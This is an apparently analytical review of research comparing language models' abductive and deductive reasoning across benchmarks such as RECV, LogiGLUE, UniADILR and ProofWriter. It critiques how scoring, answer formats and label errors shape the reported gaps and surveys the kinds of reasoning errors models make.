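Language models did worse on abduction than on deduction in both RECV and the matched logic tests. Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in an older comparison, *Towards LOGIGLUE*. They ran several models on a collection of existing reasoning datasets, and the models were best at abduction, then deduction, then induction. Salimi and colleagues cite this finding in their survey, but the published results they pooled had a median accuracy of 79.96% on deduction, 42.50% on abduction and 28.8% on induction.

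The pooled results come from the RECV paper and two other studies. *Evaluating Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Sheng, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the UniADILR benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, first posted 2023) tested models on fifteen existing datasets. All three studies and LogiGLUE include GPT-4, so its scores can be compared across them.

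| Benchmark | GPT-4 on deduction | GPT-4 on abduction |
|---|---|---|
| LogiGLUE | 75% | 99% |
| RECV | 86% | 61% |
| Fifteen existing datasets | 77% | 35% |
| UniADILR | 55% | 12% |

These figures are averages over each benchmark's datasets or settings, and "GPT-4" may cover several versions of the model. Even so, the model is unlikely to explain a range from 12% to 99% on what is supposedly one ability, so most of the variation must come from differences between the tests.

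### A category with one test in it

LogiGLUE contains 24 datasets, and Luo and colleagues kept 14 of them for testing. Eight of the 14 are deductive, three are inductive, two mix several types, and only one is abductive. The claim that models are best at abduction therefore rests on a single dataset, AbductionRules.

Researchers generated AbductionRules from templates. Each item gives facts, rules and a statement that they do not yet imply, and the model has to supply the missing fact. GPT-4 got 98.76% of these right. Its scores on the eight deductive datasets ranged from 52% to 97%, with the highest on bAbI, a set of simple puzzles about who is afraid of which animal. If bAbI had been the only deductive test, GPT-4 would have scored almost the same on deduction and abduction.

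For the smallest of the three large models, Llama 2 7B, they more or less did. Luo and colleagues give it 52.5% on abduction and an average of 48.05% on deduction, but the eight deductive scores in their table average 51.3%. (GPT-4's printed deductive average is also slightly too low, at 73.59% instead of 75.1%.)

They suggest that models do well at abduction because large amounts of training text have taught them what plausible causes look like. That explanation fits AbductionRules poorly, because artificial rules determine the answer. Flan-T5, a much smaller model, scored 3.76% on it. After training on ten of the LogiGLUE datasets, including a version of AbductionRules about animals, it scored 96.1% on the test version, which is about people, so it seems to have learned the template.

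The same paper's training experiments cover more datasets, three abductive and five deductive. The researchers trained a separate copy of Flan-T5 on each dataset and tested it on new items from that dataset. The abductive scores were 100%, 78.3% and 72.3%, averaging 83.5%, and the deductive scores averaged 81.9%. Scores varied far more with the source of the items than with the type of reasoning. They were between 83% and 100% on the computer-generated datasets of both types, and between 61% and 78% on the human-written ones.

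The number of possible answers also affects the comparison. On α-NLI, an abductive dataset, the model chooses between two explanations, so guessing gets 50%. On FOLIO, a deductive dataset, the possible answers are true, false and uncertain, so guessing gets about 33%. Flan-T5 scores 78.3% on α-NLI and 66.7% on FOLIO, a gap of about 12 points. Correcting for guessing, with the formula that Bennett's S uses for agreement between annotators, gives 57% and 50%, a gap of about 7 points.

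### What went into the pooled medians

Salimi and colleagues treated each combination of model, method and dataset as one data point, so a score on VitaminC's 30 abductive items counts as much as a score on the 640 abductive test items in UniADILR's larger half. The newest models in the pool date from 2024. The survey's scatter plot pairs each model's abductive and deductive scores, but the two scores can come from unrelated datasets, such as stories with a missing middle and puzzles about frightened wolves. Salimi and colleagues advise caution because few studies have tested the same models on several types of reasoning under the same conditions.

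The abduction median is low because of the two studies other than RECV. Accuracy on RECV's abductive items ranged from 42% to 79% across settings, so nearly all of its points lie above the pooled median.

Xu and colleagues' results table is enough to reconstruct their contribution to the pool, which uses four of their models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) with two prompts each. The 40 scores on five deductive datasets have a median of 73%, and the 32 scores on four abductive datasets have a median of 30%. No abductive score is higher than 49%.

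Some of the abductive scores look wrong. On α-NLI, where chance is 50%, all eight scores are between 28% and 39%. The older models in the same paper scored between 74% and 81% on that dataset without worked examples. Models are very unlikely to be truly worse than chance on a task with two options, so the more likely cause is a fault in the prompts, the answer parsing or the answer key. GPT-4's 40% on AbductionRules (34% with a step-by-step prompt) is also hard to reconcile with the 99% it scored in LogiGLUE, although the samples and prompts were different.

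If correcting the α-NLI scores put all eight above 50%, the median of the 32 scores would rise only from 30% to about 34%. But if the AbductionRules scores were also above 50%, half of the 32 scores would be high and the other half would be 38% or lower. The median would then fall between the two groups and would not be typical of either.

### Finding the premises of a guess

UniADILR (Sheng et al.) is the best controlled of the pooled studies, because its deductive, inductive and abductive items share a vocabulary and an answer format. The deductive and abductive items follow the same patterns as Peirce's bean example. The inductive items involve inferring a general rule from a particular case, such as concluding from one white swan that every swan is white.

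The model has to identify the premises of a given conclusion in a passage that also contains 10 to 20 distracting sentences. In an abductive item, the conclusion might be "Sam is a wumpus" and the right answer would be "Every wumpus is bright" and "Sam is bright". Invented words like "wumpus" keep the model from relying on world knowledge. An answer with one sentence too many or too few counts as wrong.

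GPT-4 scored 11.9% on abduction, 55.1% on deduction and 73.9% on induction. GPT-3.5 and the three Llama 2 models were also worst at abduction. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of abductive examples on the web. But the task contains little of what philosophers mean by abduction. The conclusion is given, so the model doesn't propose a hypothesis, and it doesn't compare rival ones. It has to recognize that "Sam is bright" is meant to count in favour of "Sam is a wumpus". A model that looks for a proof will not find one, because the passage doesn't entail the conclusion.

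Two other results fit this reading. Simple retrieval methods, which pick the sentences most similar to the conclusion, scored 16.7% on the synthetic half of the benchmark across all three reasoning types, and GPT-4's abductive score was lower than that. When asked which type of reasoning they had used, the GPT models mostly answered "deduction", regardless of the item.

The difference between abduction and deduction disappeared after training. T5, a model with 780 million parameters, scored 100% on abduction after training on abductive items and 100% on deduction after training on deductive ones, so the abductive items are not harder to learn. However, the trained models did much worse on the human-checked half of UniADILR, which has the same logic but a richer vocabulary. They had probably learned a pattern in the sentences and not much about explanation.

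T5 also transferred poorly between reasoning types. It scored 9.8% on abduction after training only on deduction, and 32.3% on deduction after training only on abduction. Salimi and colleagues included fine-tuned models in their pool, even where the training and test types differed. They therefore appear to have counted the 9.8% as evidence about abduction, along with the 100%, even though it came from a model trained on the wrong task.

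Salimi and colleagues take the pooled gap as consistent with the view that abduction needs abilities that deductive tests don't exercise, such as generating hypotheses and judging plausibility. This may well be true, but the pool is weak evidence for it because six of its nine abductive test sets give the model the hypothesis or a choice of two. These are the three in RECV, the two halves of UniADILR, and α-NLI.

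### Different mistakes on the fifteen datasets

Xu and colleagues also had ten graduate students read explanations from three older models (ChatGPT, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Google's BARD) and sort the faulty ones by cause. Some had problems with evidence. In 33% of the faulty cases the model had chosen the wrong facts or missed necessary ones, and in 27% it had used facts that contradicted the text or had no basis in it. The students also assigned each case one of three reasoning faults. The model started from the wrong angle in 44% of cases, made a mistake along the way in 36%, and gave no reasoning in 19%.

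Invented facts were most common in deductive tasks, and missing reasoning was most common in abductive ones, where a model would list the given facts and then state an answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that working backwards from an observation is less natural for a model than working forwards from premises. ChatGPT often started from the wrong angle in abductive tasks but seldom in deductive ones, while BARD did the reverse.

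When the models answered abductive questions correctly, they explained their answers better than they did on deductive tasks. BARD scored 75% on α-NLI, and every correct answer came with a correct and complete explanation. It scored 79% on bAbI's deductive puzzles, but only 45% with a correct and complete explanation. The comparison slightly favors abduction, since explaining a choice between two short sentences is easier than listing every step of a deduction.

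The ranking of reasoning types changed even within this one paper. On the fifteen datasets, the older models did best at deduction and worst at induction. Xu and colleagues then built NeuLR, a dataset that replaces names and properties with random strings so that general knowledge cannot help. On NeuLR, induction was easiest overall and abduction was by far the hardest, with scores of 7% to 12% without worked examples. Salimi and colleagues later tested newer models on 250 of NeuLR's abductive items, and GPT-5.4 got 70.8%.

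### Choosing an explanation and producing one

Three of Xu and colleagues' four abductive datasets require the model to write its answer, while three of their five deductive datasets offer a fixed set of labels. This difference doesn't necessarily explain the gap, because writing an answer isn't always harder. GPT-4 scored 98% and 84% on the two deductive datasets with written answers, and between 59% and 75% on the three with labels. In one bAbI puzzle, wolves are afraid of mice, Gertrude is a wolf, and the model has to write what Gertrude is afraid of, but the premises allow only one answer.

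An abductive question usually has more possible answers than a deductive one. Salimi and colleagues measured the effect of this most clearly in their survey, which ran eleven models on the medical dataset DDXPlus in two formats. Given a patient's case, the model either ranked a list of candidate diagnoses or wrote down three diagnoses without a list. Both formats can be scored by whether the correct diagnosis is among the model's top three.

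| Model | Ranking a list | Writing three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 63.0% |

All eleven models scored 36 to 48 percentage points lower without the list. That drop is about as large as the gap between deduction and abduction in the pooled medians, even though the tasks with and without the list are both abductive and come from the same field of medicine.

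Some of the drop comes from chance and scoring more than from hypothesis generation. With a list of ten candidates, for example, a random order would put the right one in the top three 30% of the time. Without a list, the model has to name the diagnosis itself. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the diagnoses and accepted synonyms but not broader or narrower terms. An answer of "pneumonia" for a case of bacterial pneumonia would have got no credit, though a doctor would count it as nearly right.

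The other paired datasets don't show the same drop. On ART, which contains α-NLI, the model reads two observations from a story and either chooses or writes an explanation of what happened in between. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 87.2% of the time, and the judge accepted 94.0% of the explanations it wrote. These percentages measure different things, because the model has to find the better of two explanations when choosing but only has to produce an acceptable one when writing.

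### How many answers count as right

An abduction test can look easy or very hard depending on how it is scored. AbductionRules and the abductive part of ProofWriter, another dataset, both give the model a theory and a statement that doesn't follow from it, and ask what is missing. In Salimi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on AbductionRules and 21.5% on ProofWriter. The next best model, GPT-4o, scored 95.2% and 14.0%.

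For AbductionRules, the model has to give one missing fact. For ProofWriter, it has to list every fact that would be enough by itself, and the answer is correct only if the whole list matches. Suppose that the theory contains these sentences:

- If someone is kind and big, they are green.
- If someone is rough, they are green.
- Bob is kind.

The statement to explain is that Bob is green, and either "Bob is big" or "Bob is rough" would explain it. A model that answers only "Bob is big" gives a good explanation but scores zero for accuracy.

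Salimi and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the example, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67. GPT-5.4's F1 on ProofWriter was 61.6%, so many of its wrong answers were probably partly right. Requiring an exact match on the full list tests thoroughness as much as abduction. Few deduction tests do the equivalent and ask for every conclusion that follows from a theory.

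The choice of scoring rule matters even more for everyday explanations, where no one can list all the right answers in advance. Xu and colleagues scored the written explanations for ART by whether they matched a reference answer in meaning. Salimi and colleagues asked their judge whether each explanation was a valid link between the two observations. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B and also had three other abductive tests in common.

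| Test | Xu and colleagues | Salimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ART, writing an explanation | 17% | 74.0% |
| ART, choosing an explanation | 39% | 64.2% |
| AbductionRules | 42% | 68.0% |
| ProofWriter, abduction | 10% | 1.5% |

The 57-point difference in the top row probably comes mostly from the scoring. Many explanations can connect two events in a story, and a sensible one that differs from the reference is wrong under one scoring rule and right under the other. The remaining rows differ in sample, prompt and, for ProofWriter, probably also in how complete the answer had to be. The 39% is one of the suspect below-chance scores.

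A looser scoring rule makes the result depend on the judge's preferences. On UNcommonsense, which tests how well models explain unlikely outcomes, the judge preferred GPT-5.4's explanations to crowd workers' 84% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2's 54.5% of the time. But an automatic measure of similarity to the human explanations ranked DeepSeek-V3.2 first of eleven models and GPT-5.4 close to the bottom.

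### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The matched logic tests already use the same sentences for deduction and abduction, and UniADILR nearly does. But the results on DDXPlus show that the answer format also has to match, and the simplest way to ensure this is to test both kinds of reasoning in both formats.

| | Choosing from a list | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Deduction** | Which of these conclusions follows? | What follows? |
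| **Abduction** | Which of these hypotheses best explains the observation? | What would explain the observation? |

If abduction were harder than deduction by a similar amount in both columns, the direction of inference would probably be the reason. If it were harder only in the right-hand column, the difficulty would be in coming up with hypotheses. LogiGLUE and RECV each fill at most one column, and the DDXPlus tests fill the bottom row but have no deductive counterpart.

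Deductive and abductive questions should offer the same number of answer options, so that guessing succeeds equally often. The wrong options should also be equally tempting, which is harder to arrange. A wrong deductive option is wrong because it doesn't follow from the premises, however plausible it sounds, but a wrong abductive option has to be a worse explanation than the right one, and people can disagree about that. For written answers, a scorer should accept any valid conclusion to a deductive question and any adequate explanation for an abductive one, instead of requiring each answer to match a single reference.

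The choice of prompt also affects scores. In Xu and colleagues' tests, text-davinci-003 got 75% on AbductionRules without worked examples and 35% with three. A comparison that used the better prompt for one type of reasoning and the worse prompt for the other could greatly distort the gap between them.

Finally, a fair comparison needs human scores on the same items, because equal scores on two tests don't mean the tests are equally hard. Salimi and colleagues report human scores for four abductive tests. On True Detective, a set of long mystery stories, GPT-5.4 solved 42.9%, and the average person solves 47%. On the murder mysteries in another dataset, MuSR, it solved 60.8%, and people average 92.1%. The model was more accurate on MuSR, but it was more than 30 points below the human average there and only about 4 points below it on True Detective. Without human scores for deductive tests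 as well, a difference of 10 or 20 points between the two types is weak evidence of which is harder for models.

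## How models fail on deductive claims

About three quarters of the models' errors on RECV were on deductive items, because most RECV items are deductive. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues read a sample of the rationales and found that the causes of error differed between datasets.

| Dataset | Main causes of deductive errors |
|---|---|
| VitaminC | The model's prior beliefs shaped its rationale, or it attended to only part of the claim or evidence |
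| CLIMATE-FEVER | The relevant evidence was only implicit, or the verdict depended on the order of events |
| PHEMEPlus | The model fixed on particular details and missed how the claim and evidence were related as a whole |

The paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how common each cause was. Its error analysis also covers only items that at least three models got wrong, which favours items with a faulty reference verdict. Most good models will disagree with a wrong verdict, so these items nearly always qualify. Only one or two models may fail a hard item with a correct verdict, which would exclude it from the sample.

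### The Peking University claim

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues illustrate deductive failure with the VitaminC claim "Peking University is in a unitary sovereign state that's located in East ..." The evidence describes the university as a major Chinese research university in Beijing and a member of the C9 League. The reference verdict is "refuted", but all the models answered "supports", on the grounds that China is a sovereign country. The researchers conclude that the models relied on part of the evidence and ignored the claim.

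However, the models' verdict seems to be right:

1. Peking University is in Beijing (stated in the evidence).
2. Beijing is in China (background knowledge, and strongly hinted at by "Chinese").
3. China is a unitary sovereign state in East Asia.

The claim follows from these three premises. A reader who allows no background knowledge would answer "not enough information", but "refuted" is wrong under every standard of support because nothing in the evidence counts against the claim. The models' rationale also addresses the claim directly, since the claim is about what kind of state the university is in.

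The wrong verdict may be an annotation mistake. It may also come from VitaminC's use of real and synthetic edits to Wikipedia, since a claim could end up with the verdict for a different version of the sentence. Either way, a RECV annotator, who had no way to reject a verdict, marked the pair deductive.

Removing this item would lower the average deductive error rate on VitaminC only from 10.3% to 10.1%, but the effect would be much larger if such items were common. Seo and colleagues found wrong labels on 6.7% of their fact-checking examples. If the same share of VitaminC's 470 deductive items were mislabeled, that would be about 31 items, and a typical setting made only 48 errors on all 470. Nobody has measured the actual share, but when error rates are this low, a few wrong labels can account for a large part of the errors.

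Logic tests also have questionable labels. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists seven FOLIO problems that appear to have annotation errors. In an example from *Prove What You Can* (2026), the premises place Beijing in northern China, and the model must judge whether it is in southern China. The reference label is "uncertain", which is correct by strict logic because no premise states that a city can't be in both. The model answered "false", which is correct given ordinary knowledge of geography.

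### Letting prior beliefs override the text

Background knowledge causes errors when a model uses it to answer a question that the text leaves open. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) give an example from ProofWriter, whose problems consist of simple facts and rules. Bob is smart, and smart people are green, so Bob is green. The question is whether Bob is white. No rule settles this, so the correct answer is "unknown". Claude Sonnet 4 answered "false", reasoning that people in logic problems typically have one main colour.

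Such errors are now rare on this kind of problem. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 98.4% of 600 ProofWriter problems correctly, so it made about ten errors of any kind. Models make more such errors on stories about familiar subjects, as GPT-4o's belief bias on ContextHub showed.

The effect should disappear when a model has no beliefs about the subject, and there is some evidence that it does. *SylloBio-NLI* (Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested eight small open-weight models on arguments about which genes belong to which biological pathways. Replacing the real gene names with invented ones made little difference to the scores, probably because the models knew little about these pathways.

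### Missing implicit links and the order of events

Rao and Callison-Burch give a simple example of an implicit link, in which the claim is that water boils at 100°C and the document gives the boiling point as 212°F. The fact-checking model MiniCheck-7B rejected the claim because the two texts share no number and neither mentions the conversion. A smaller verifier that Rao and Callison-Burch had trained correctly accepted it, but its written reasoning falsely equates 100°C with 100°F before equating it with 212°F two sentences later.

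Errors about order can be as simple as reversing a comparison. In a puzzle that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a car show has five vehicles. The tractor is the second-newest, the limousine is newer than the hatchback but older than the sedan, and the minivan is newer than the sedan. From oldest to newest, the order must be hatchback, limousine, sedan, tractor, minivan, so the limousine is the second-oldest. Claude Sonnet 4 copied out the clue that the limousine is older than the sedan, restated it as "newer", and answered that the hatchback was the second-oldest. (Wang and colleagues also print the hatchback as the correct answer, which must be a slip, since they present the case as a failure.)

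Claude Sonnet 4 got 99.7% of 300 such puzzles right, so it seldom misreads a clue that is stated outright. Real evidence is harder because its sentences may describe events out of order or give dates for only some of them. This probably explains why Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues found so many errors of this kind in CLIMATE-FEVER, where the evidence for each claim is several separate Wikipedia sentences.

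### Being misled by shared wording

A model may accept a claim because most of its words also appear in the evidence. It could easily make this mistake on one of RECV's deductive examples. The claim is a message of sympathy for the 148 passengers and crew of the Germanwings plane that crashed in the French Alps. According to the evidence, 144 passengers and six crew were on board, and all 150 died. The verdict is "refuted" because the number is wrong, although the crash and the place match.

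Models can do well on many tests mostly by matching words. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 examples from LLMAggreFact, a collection of nine claim verification datasets. They kept the 24,100 reasoning traces whose verdict agreed with the reference label and checked 100 of them by hand. They then sorted 1,000 traces by the main strategy each used.

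| Strategy | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | A claim about cleaning a medical instrument appears word for word in the document | By far the most common |
| Drawing out an implication | A reviewer praises the shrimp, so the restaurant uses fresh ingredients | Much less common; more frequent in two datasets, FactCheck-GPT and WiCE |
| Noting missing information | The document does not connect a star's temperature to its mass | From under 1% to over 70%, depending on the dataset |
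| Combining sentences | Several bad reviews together show that the food is poor | Small share overall, but about half of one news dataset |
| Noticing a mismatch in scope | The claim covers conservation of mass and energy, the document only energy | Much less common; more frequent in the same two datasets |
| Checking step by step | Each ingredient in a recipe step appears in the document | At most about 0.9% in any dataset |

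These strategies occur in both deductive and abductive reasoning. For example, the inference about the shrimp is abductive, because a cook can make frozen shrimp taste good.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a high score on LLMAggreFact mainly reflects a model's ability to find and match the relevant passage. This is plausible, but their method probably exaggerates the role of matching, because they discarded the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, and hard examples are likelier to be among those. They also report 27,988 instances of direct matching but only 24,100 traces, so the count may include the discarded traces or several instances per trace. All the traces come from a single model, and another model might reach the same verdicts in other ways.

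### The errors of a small verifier

Rao and Callison-Burch also used the traces to train a verifier called ClaimTrace, a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They tested it on held-out examples from LLMAggreFact, scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, and claims based on school-level maths problems, and sorted its errors by cause.

| Test | Most common errors | Measured as a share of |
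|---|---|---|
| LLMAggreFact | Misled by shared wording (5.3%); failing to combine sentences (4.6%) | All examples |
| SciFact | Overcautiousness (41.4%); mishandled negation or time (32.8%) | Errors |
| Maths claims | Wrong arithmetic (43.2%); overcautiousness (25.0%); failing to combine sentences (22.7%) | Errors |

Overcautiousness here means rejecting a claim unless the document states every part of it. It was the largest error category on SciFact, while the largest on LLMAggreFact was being misled by shared wording, which is almost the opposite mistake. The researchers infer that no single fix would help everywhere, since making a verifier rely less on shared wording would do little for scientific claims.

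These figures are a poor guide to larger models. ClaimTrace is tiny, and the researchers stored its parameters at reduced precision (4 bits each), which usually reduces accuracy. It learned only from examples that GPT-4o-mini had judged correctly, which left out many of the harder ones. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a larger model might have a different pattern of errors. The shares of errors also don't show how often ClaimTrace failed. Overcautiousness would account for about 21 errors on SciFact if ClaimTrace made 50 in total, and about four if it made 10. On maths claims, both ClaimTrace and a specialised verifier with 7 billion parameters did little better than guessing.

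### Failing to apply a single rule

Older models were much less accurate on some rules of inference than on others. In Wysocka and colleagues' tests, models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Without worked examples, their average accuracy was 70% on generalised modus ponens ("every member of pathway F is a member of pathway G; this gene is a member of F; so it is a member of G") and 23% on disjunctive syllogism ("P or Q; not P; so Q").

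Guessing would give 50%, so not knowing the rule can't fully explain a score of 23%. Unusable answers may be part of the cause. One model, Mixtral, replied with irrelevant text 37% of the time, and the researchers seem to have scored such replies as wrong. Another cause is a preference for one answer. The base version of Gemma 7B, for example, often answered "true" whatever the conclusion was. Rewording an argument without changing its logic also moved the scores a lot, especially when the prompt contained no worked examples.

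A model may answer wrongly in a long text because it didn't use the relevant premises, because it failed to combine them, or because it leans towards "yes" or "no" whatever the evidence. To separate the lean from the other causes, Sainath, in *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, gave three open-weight models a control prompt of the same length and format with the evidence removed, and subtracted the result. Many apparent failures on rules such as modus tollens and disjunctive syllogism came from the lean, and correcting for it raised accuracy to between 83% and 93% on several rules. The correction needed depended on whether the evidence was at the start, middle or end of the text, so no single adjustment would work for every document.

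The newest models in either study date from 2024, and later models show this weakness much less. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model on the ordering puzzles and on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, where problems need up to five steps. Every score was between 96% and 100%.

Researchers can also measure how much a model's faulty inferences lower its accuracy by having it translate a problem into formal logic and letting a program called a solver do the inference. In earlier studies, this raised GPT-4's accuracy on ProofWriter by about 12 percentage points and GPT-4o's by about 19. For GPT-5 the gain was 0.06 points. The earlier systems also used extra checks or retries, which inflated their gains, but a solver clearly can no longer raise accuracy much on short problems.

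### Invented premises and invalid steps

A chain of reasoning can go wrong because a premise is not in the text or because a step does not follow. *Deductive Beam Search* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024) calls these grounding errors and logic errors. In its example, Randy spends $10 on lunch and then a quarter of his remaining money on a $5 ice cream. The correct next step is that he had 5 × 4 = $20 left after lunch. Writing 10 × 4 = $40 is a grounding error because it uses the wrong number from the text. Jumping straight to "Randy had 20 + 10 = $30 at first" is a logic error because no earlier step established the 20, even though $30 is the right answer.

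One of GPT-5's errors in Wang and colleagues' tests was a grounding error. The question was whether Teresa is mournful, creates a memorial garden and helps the community heal. GPT-5 proved the last part correctly. Teresa shares memories or plants flowers, and she does not plant flowers, so she shares memories, and people who share memories help the community heal. For the garden, however, GPT-5 cited a sentence saying that Teresa creates one because she honours loved ones. The text contains no such sentence, and the only person it connects with memorial gardens is Amir. The argument is valid but relies on an invented premise, so the answer should have been "uncertain".

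Wang and colleagues collected 169 of GPT-5's errors and had four language models sort them by majority vote. They classed 76.3% as reasoning errors and 17.8% as invented facts, and the other 5.9% had empty or garbled reasoning. At least three of the four models agreed in 88% of cases. The reasoning category includes misreading a premise and giving the wrong answer after a correct argument, so invalid steps make up less than 76.3% of the errors.

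A model can also make errors like these and still give the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues translated 10,830 chains of reasoning from ten models into formal logic and used a theorem prover to check each step. Asked to decide whether Fiona is not big, GPT-3.5 instead proved that Anne is big, but its answer happened to be right. On another problem, GPT-4o correctly proved that Bob is white but then gave the wrong final answer.

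Models trained to reason at length produced valid proofs much more often than general models with similar accuracy. On one set of artificial problems, over 96% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains reached the right answer through a valid proof with no wrong steps. The method used to check the proofs is much less reliable on natural language. It failed to process about 1% of responses to artificial problems but 32% of responses to FOLIO, whose sentences are closer to ordinary writing.

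### Longer chains

Wang and colleagues also generated problems that need between 1 and 17 steps, with 300 problems at each of five levels. Each problem is a short story followed by a statement that is true, false or uncertain. The table shows accuracy when the model reasoned in ordinary language. The last two columns are estimates of the share of all problems in which it invented facts or made reasoning errors, calculated by multiplying the error rate at each level by the voters' proportions. Wang and colleagues do not name the model behind these accuracy figures, but it appears to be GPT-5.

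| Steps needed | All problems | True or false statements | Uncertain statements | Invented facts | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95% | 93% | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| 3–5 | 90% | 83% | 100% | 2% | 8% |
| 6–9 | 79% | 67% | 97% | 4% | 17% |
| 10–13 | 67% | 51% | 96% | 4% | 26% |
| 14–17 | 59% | 36% | 94% | 2% | 34% |

The model invented facts in about 2% to 4% of problems at every depth, while reasoning errors rose from 2% on the shortest problems to 34% on the longest. Invented facts therefore made up half of the errors on the shortest problems but only one in twenty on the longest.

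A simple model explains most of the decline. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ. With n set to the middle of each range, the accuracy on true and false statements implies that r is between 94% and 96% at every level. A language model with an r of 95% would solve about 90% of two-step problems but only 46% of fifteen-step ones. At the deepest level, a constant r of 95% would give 45% accuracy, but the actual figure is 36%, so long chains are somewhat harder than the simple model predicts.

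Accuracy on uncertain statements hardly falls, because there is no proof for the model to find. When a proof exists but the model misses it, the model probably answers "uncertain". A fact-checker that behaved this way would return "not enough information" for many claims that the evidence supports or refutes.

Some of these errors are debatable. In one problem, the model must decide whether Mason makes unfrosted cakes. The proof that he does not uses several rules about what "a baker" does, but the premises never identify Mason as a baker. The prompt allowed only explicit premises, so a strict reader should answer "uncertain", but the answer key has a definite answer. The prompt for translating problems for a solver explained how to handle such categories, which gave the solver an unfair advantage.

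That advantage may explain part of the solver's lead at 14 to 17 steps, where it was right 74% of the time. The solver cannot make an invalid step, so its errors come mostly from the model misreading sentences during translation. Wang and colleagues also discarded problems on which a language model's answer differed from the solver's, which probably removed some of the hardest ones and inflated every score in the table.

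Long reasoning chains explain little of the deductive error rate on RECV. The benchmark's VitaminC items usually have a single sentence of evidence, so few of them can need more than a handful of inference steps.

### Irrelevant facts and rules

Wang and colleagues added two kinds of distraction to problems that need six to nine steps. Adding copies of the facts and rules with the names changed had no consistent effect, and accuracy stayed between 80% and 84%. Adding true but irrelevant rules and facts, which lead to conclusions of their own, lowered accuracy from 83% with the fewest additions to 77% with the most, a difference of 18 problems out of 300. With a solver, accuracy fell from 87% to 84%.

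Accuracy also fell from 89% on the problems with the fewest rules to 65% on those with the most. But problems with more rules also tend to need longer reasoning chains, so the extra rules account for only part of this drop.

Older models reacted less predictably. In Wysocka and colleagues' tests, irrelevant premises clearly hurt Gemma 7B but sometimes improved the scores of Mistral 7B.

Fact-checking evidence contains many true statements irrelevant to the claim. Distraction by these statements may be one reason the models made more deductive errors on PHEMEPlus's news articles than on VitaminC.

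## How models fail on abductive claims

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues noticed two tendencies in the models' rationales for RECV's abductive items. The models made unqualified claims where the evidence called for qualified ones, and they were reluctant to give a verdict when the evidence was incomplete. These tendencies seem to conflict, because people who are reluctant to judge usually express doubt.

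Both tendencies are consistent with a model that treats a claim as false when the evidence does not state it. In the invented ferry example, a gale warning and a refund of every ticket for the day made it likely that the ferry did not sail. Such a model would stay within the evidence but express no doubt, writing something like "The evidence does not state that the ferry stayed in port, so the claim is false."

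### Firm verdicts on thin evidence

The models made the flat assertions on VitaminC and CLIMATE-FEVER items, and then tended to refute the claim or otherwise misjudge it. On PHEMEPlus, they failed on abductive items in much the same way as on deductive ones. Here too, the researchers give no counts.

The prompts probably encouraged the assertive tone. They described the model as an expert and asked for one sentence of reasoning and a one-word verdict, which left little room to express doubt. RECV's human annotators wrote free-text rationales, and the sample rationale the researchers gave them for the Pluto claim includes hedges such as "we can hypothesize" and "very much likely". The lack of hedges in the models' answers is therefore weak evidence that the models cannot tell a probable conclusion from a certain one.

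CLIMATE-FEVER's error counts give better evidence for the lean towards "refutes". In an average setting, the models made 43 errors on 102 abductive claims, 88 of which have the reference verdict "supported". Too high a threshold for support could by itself produce this result.

Suppose the evidence gives those 88 claims probabilities spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the model answers "supports" only above some threshold. It would get all 14 refuted claims right, so all 43 errors would be supported claims that it rejected. Rejecting 43 of the 88, or 49%, puts the threshold at about 0.74. The even spread is hypothetical, but the calculation shows that a model could have a high error rate even if it can find the right explanation, because it could judge a claim probably true and still reject it for falling short of three-to-one odds.

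Researchers could test for this by asking whether the evidence supports "the ferry did not sail" and then whether it supports "the ferry sailed". A model that rates a cancellation as likely but requires stronger proof would label both claims refuted, although one of them must be true, whereas a model that misreads the evidence would label the first refuted and the second supported. RECV includes each claim in only one form, so its error rates do not distinguish between these two failures.

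In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, GPT-4 almost never answered "neither", although this was the correct answer to half of the abduction problems. Models' reluctance to accept abductive claims may therefore be specific to tasks that ask whether a text supports a statement.

### Three proposed causes

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that models handle uncertainty badly and so turn probable conclusions into definite ones. The other is "internal alignment", which presumably means the training developers use to make a model honest and safe. A model that has learned not to assert unsupported things may refuse to endorse a claim that the evidence only makes likely. Sheng and colleagues attributed the low abductive scores on UniADILR to a shortage of abductive examples on the web.

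The first two causes each explain only one of the tendencies. Poor handling of uncertainty would explain the missing hedges, but a model that simply rounded its probabilities would label a claim with a probability of 0.75 "supported". Safety training would explain the reluctance to call claims supported, but it should also make a model hedge more. Explaining RECV's pattern requires either both causes or a strict threshold combined with a forced choice between two verdicts.

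No one has directly tested any of the three explanations on claim verification. To test the first, researchers would have to ask models for probabilities and check how often claims rated 75% likely turn out to be true. To test the second, they would have to compare the same model before and after safety training, but RECV covers only finished commercial models.

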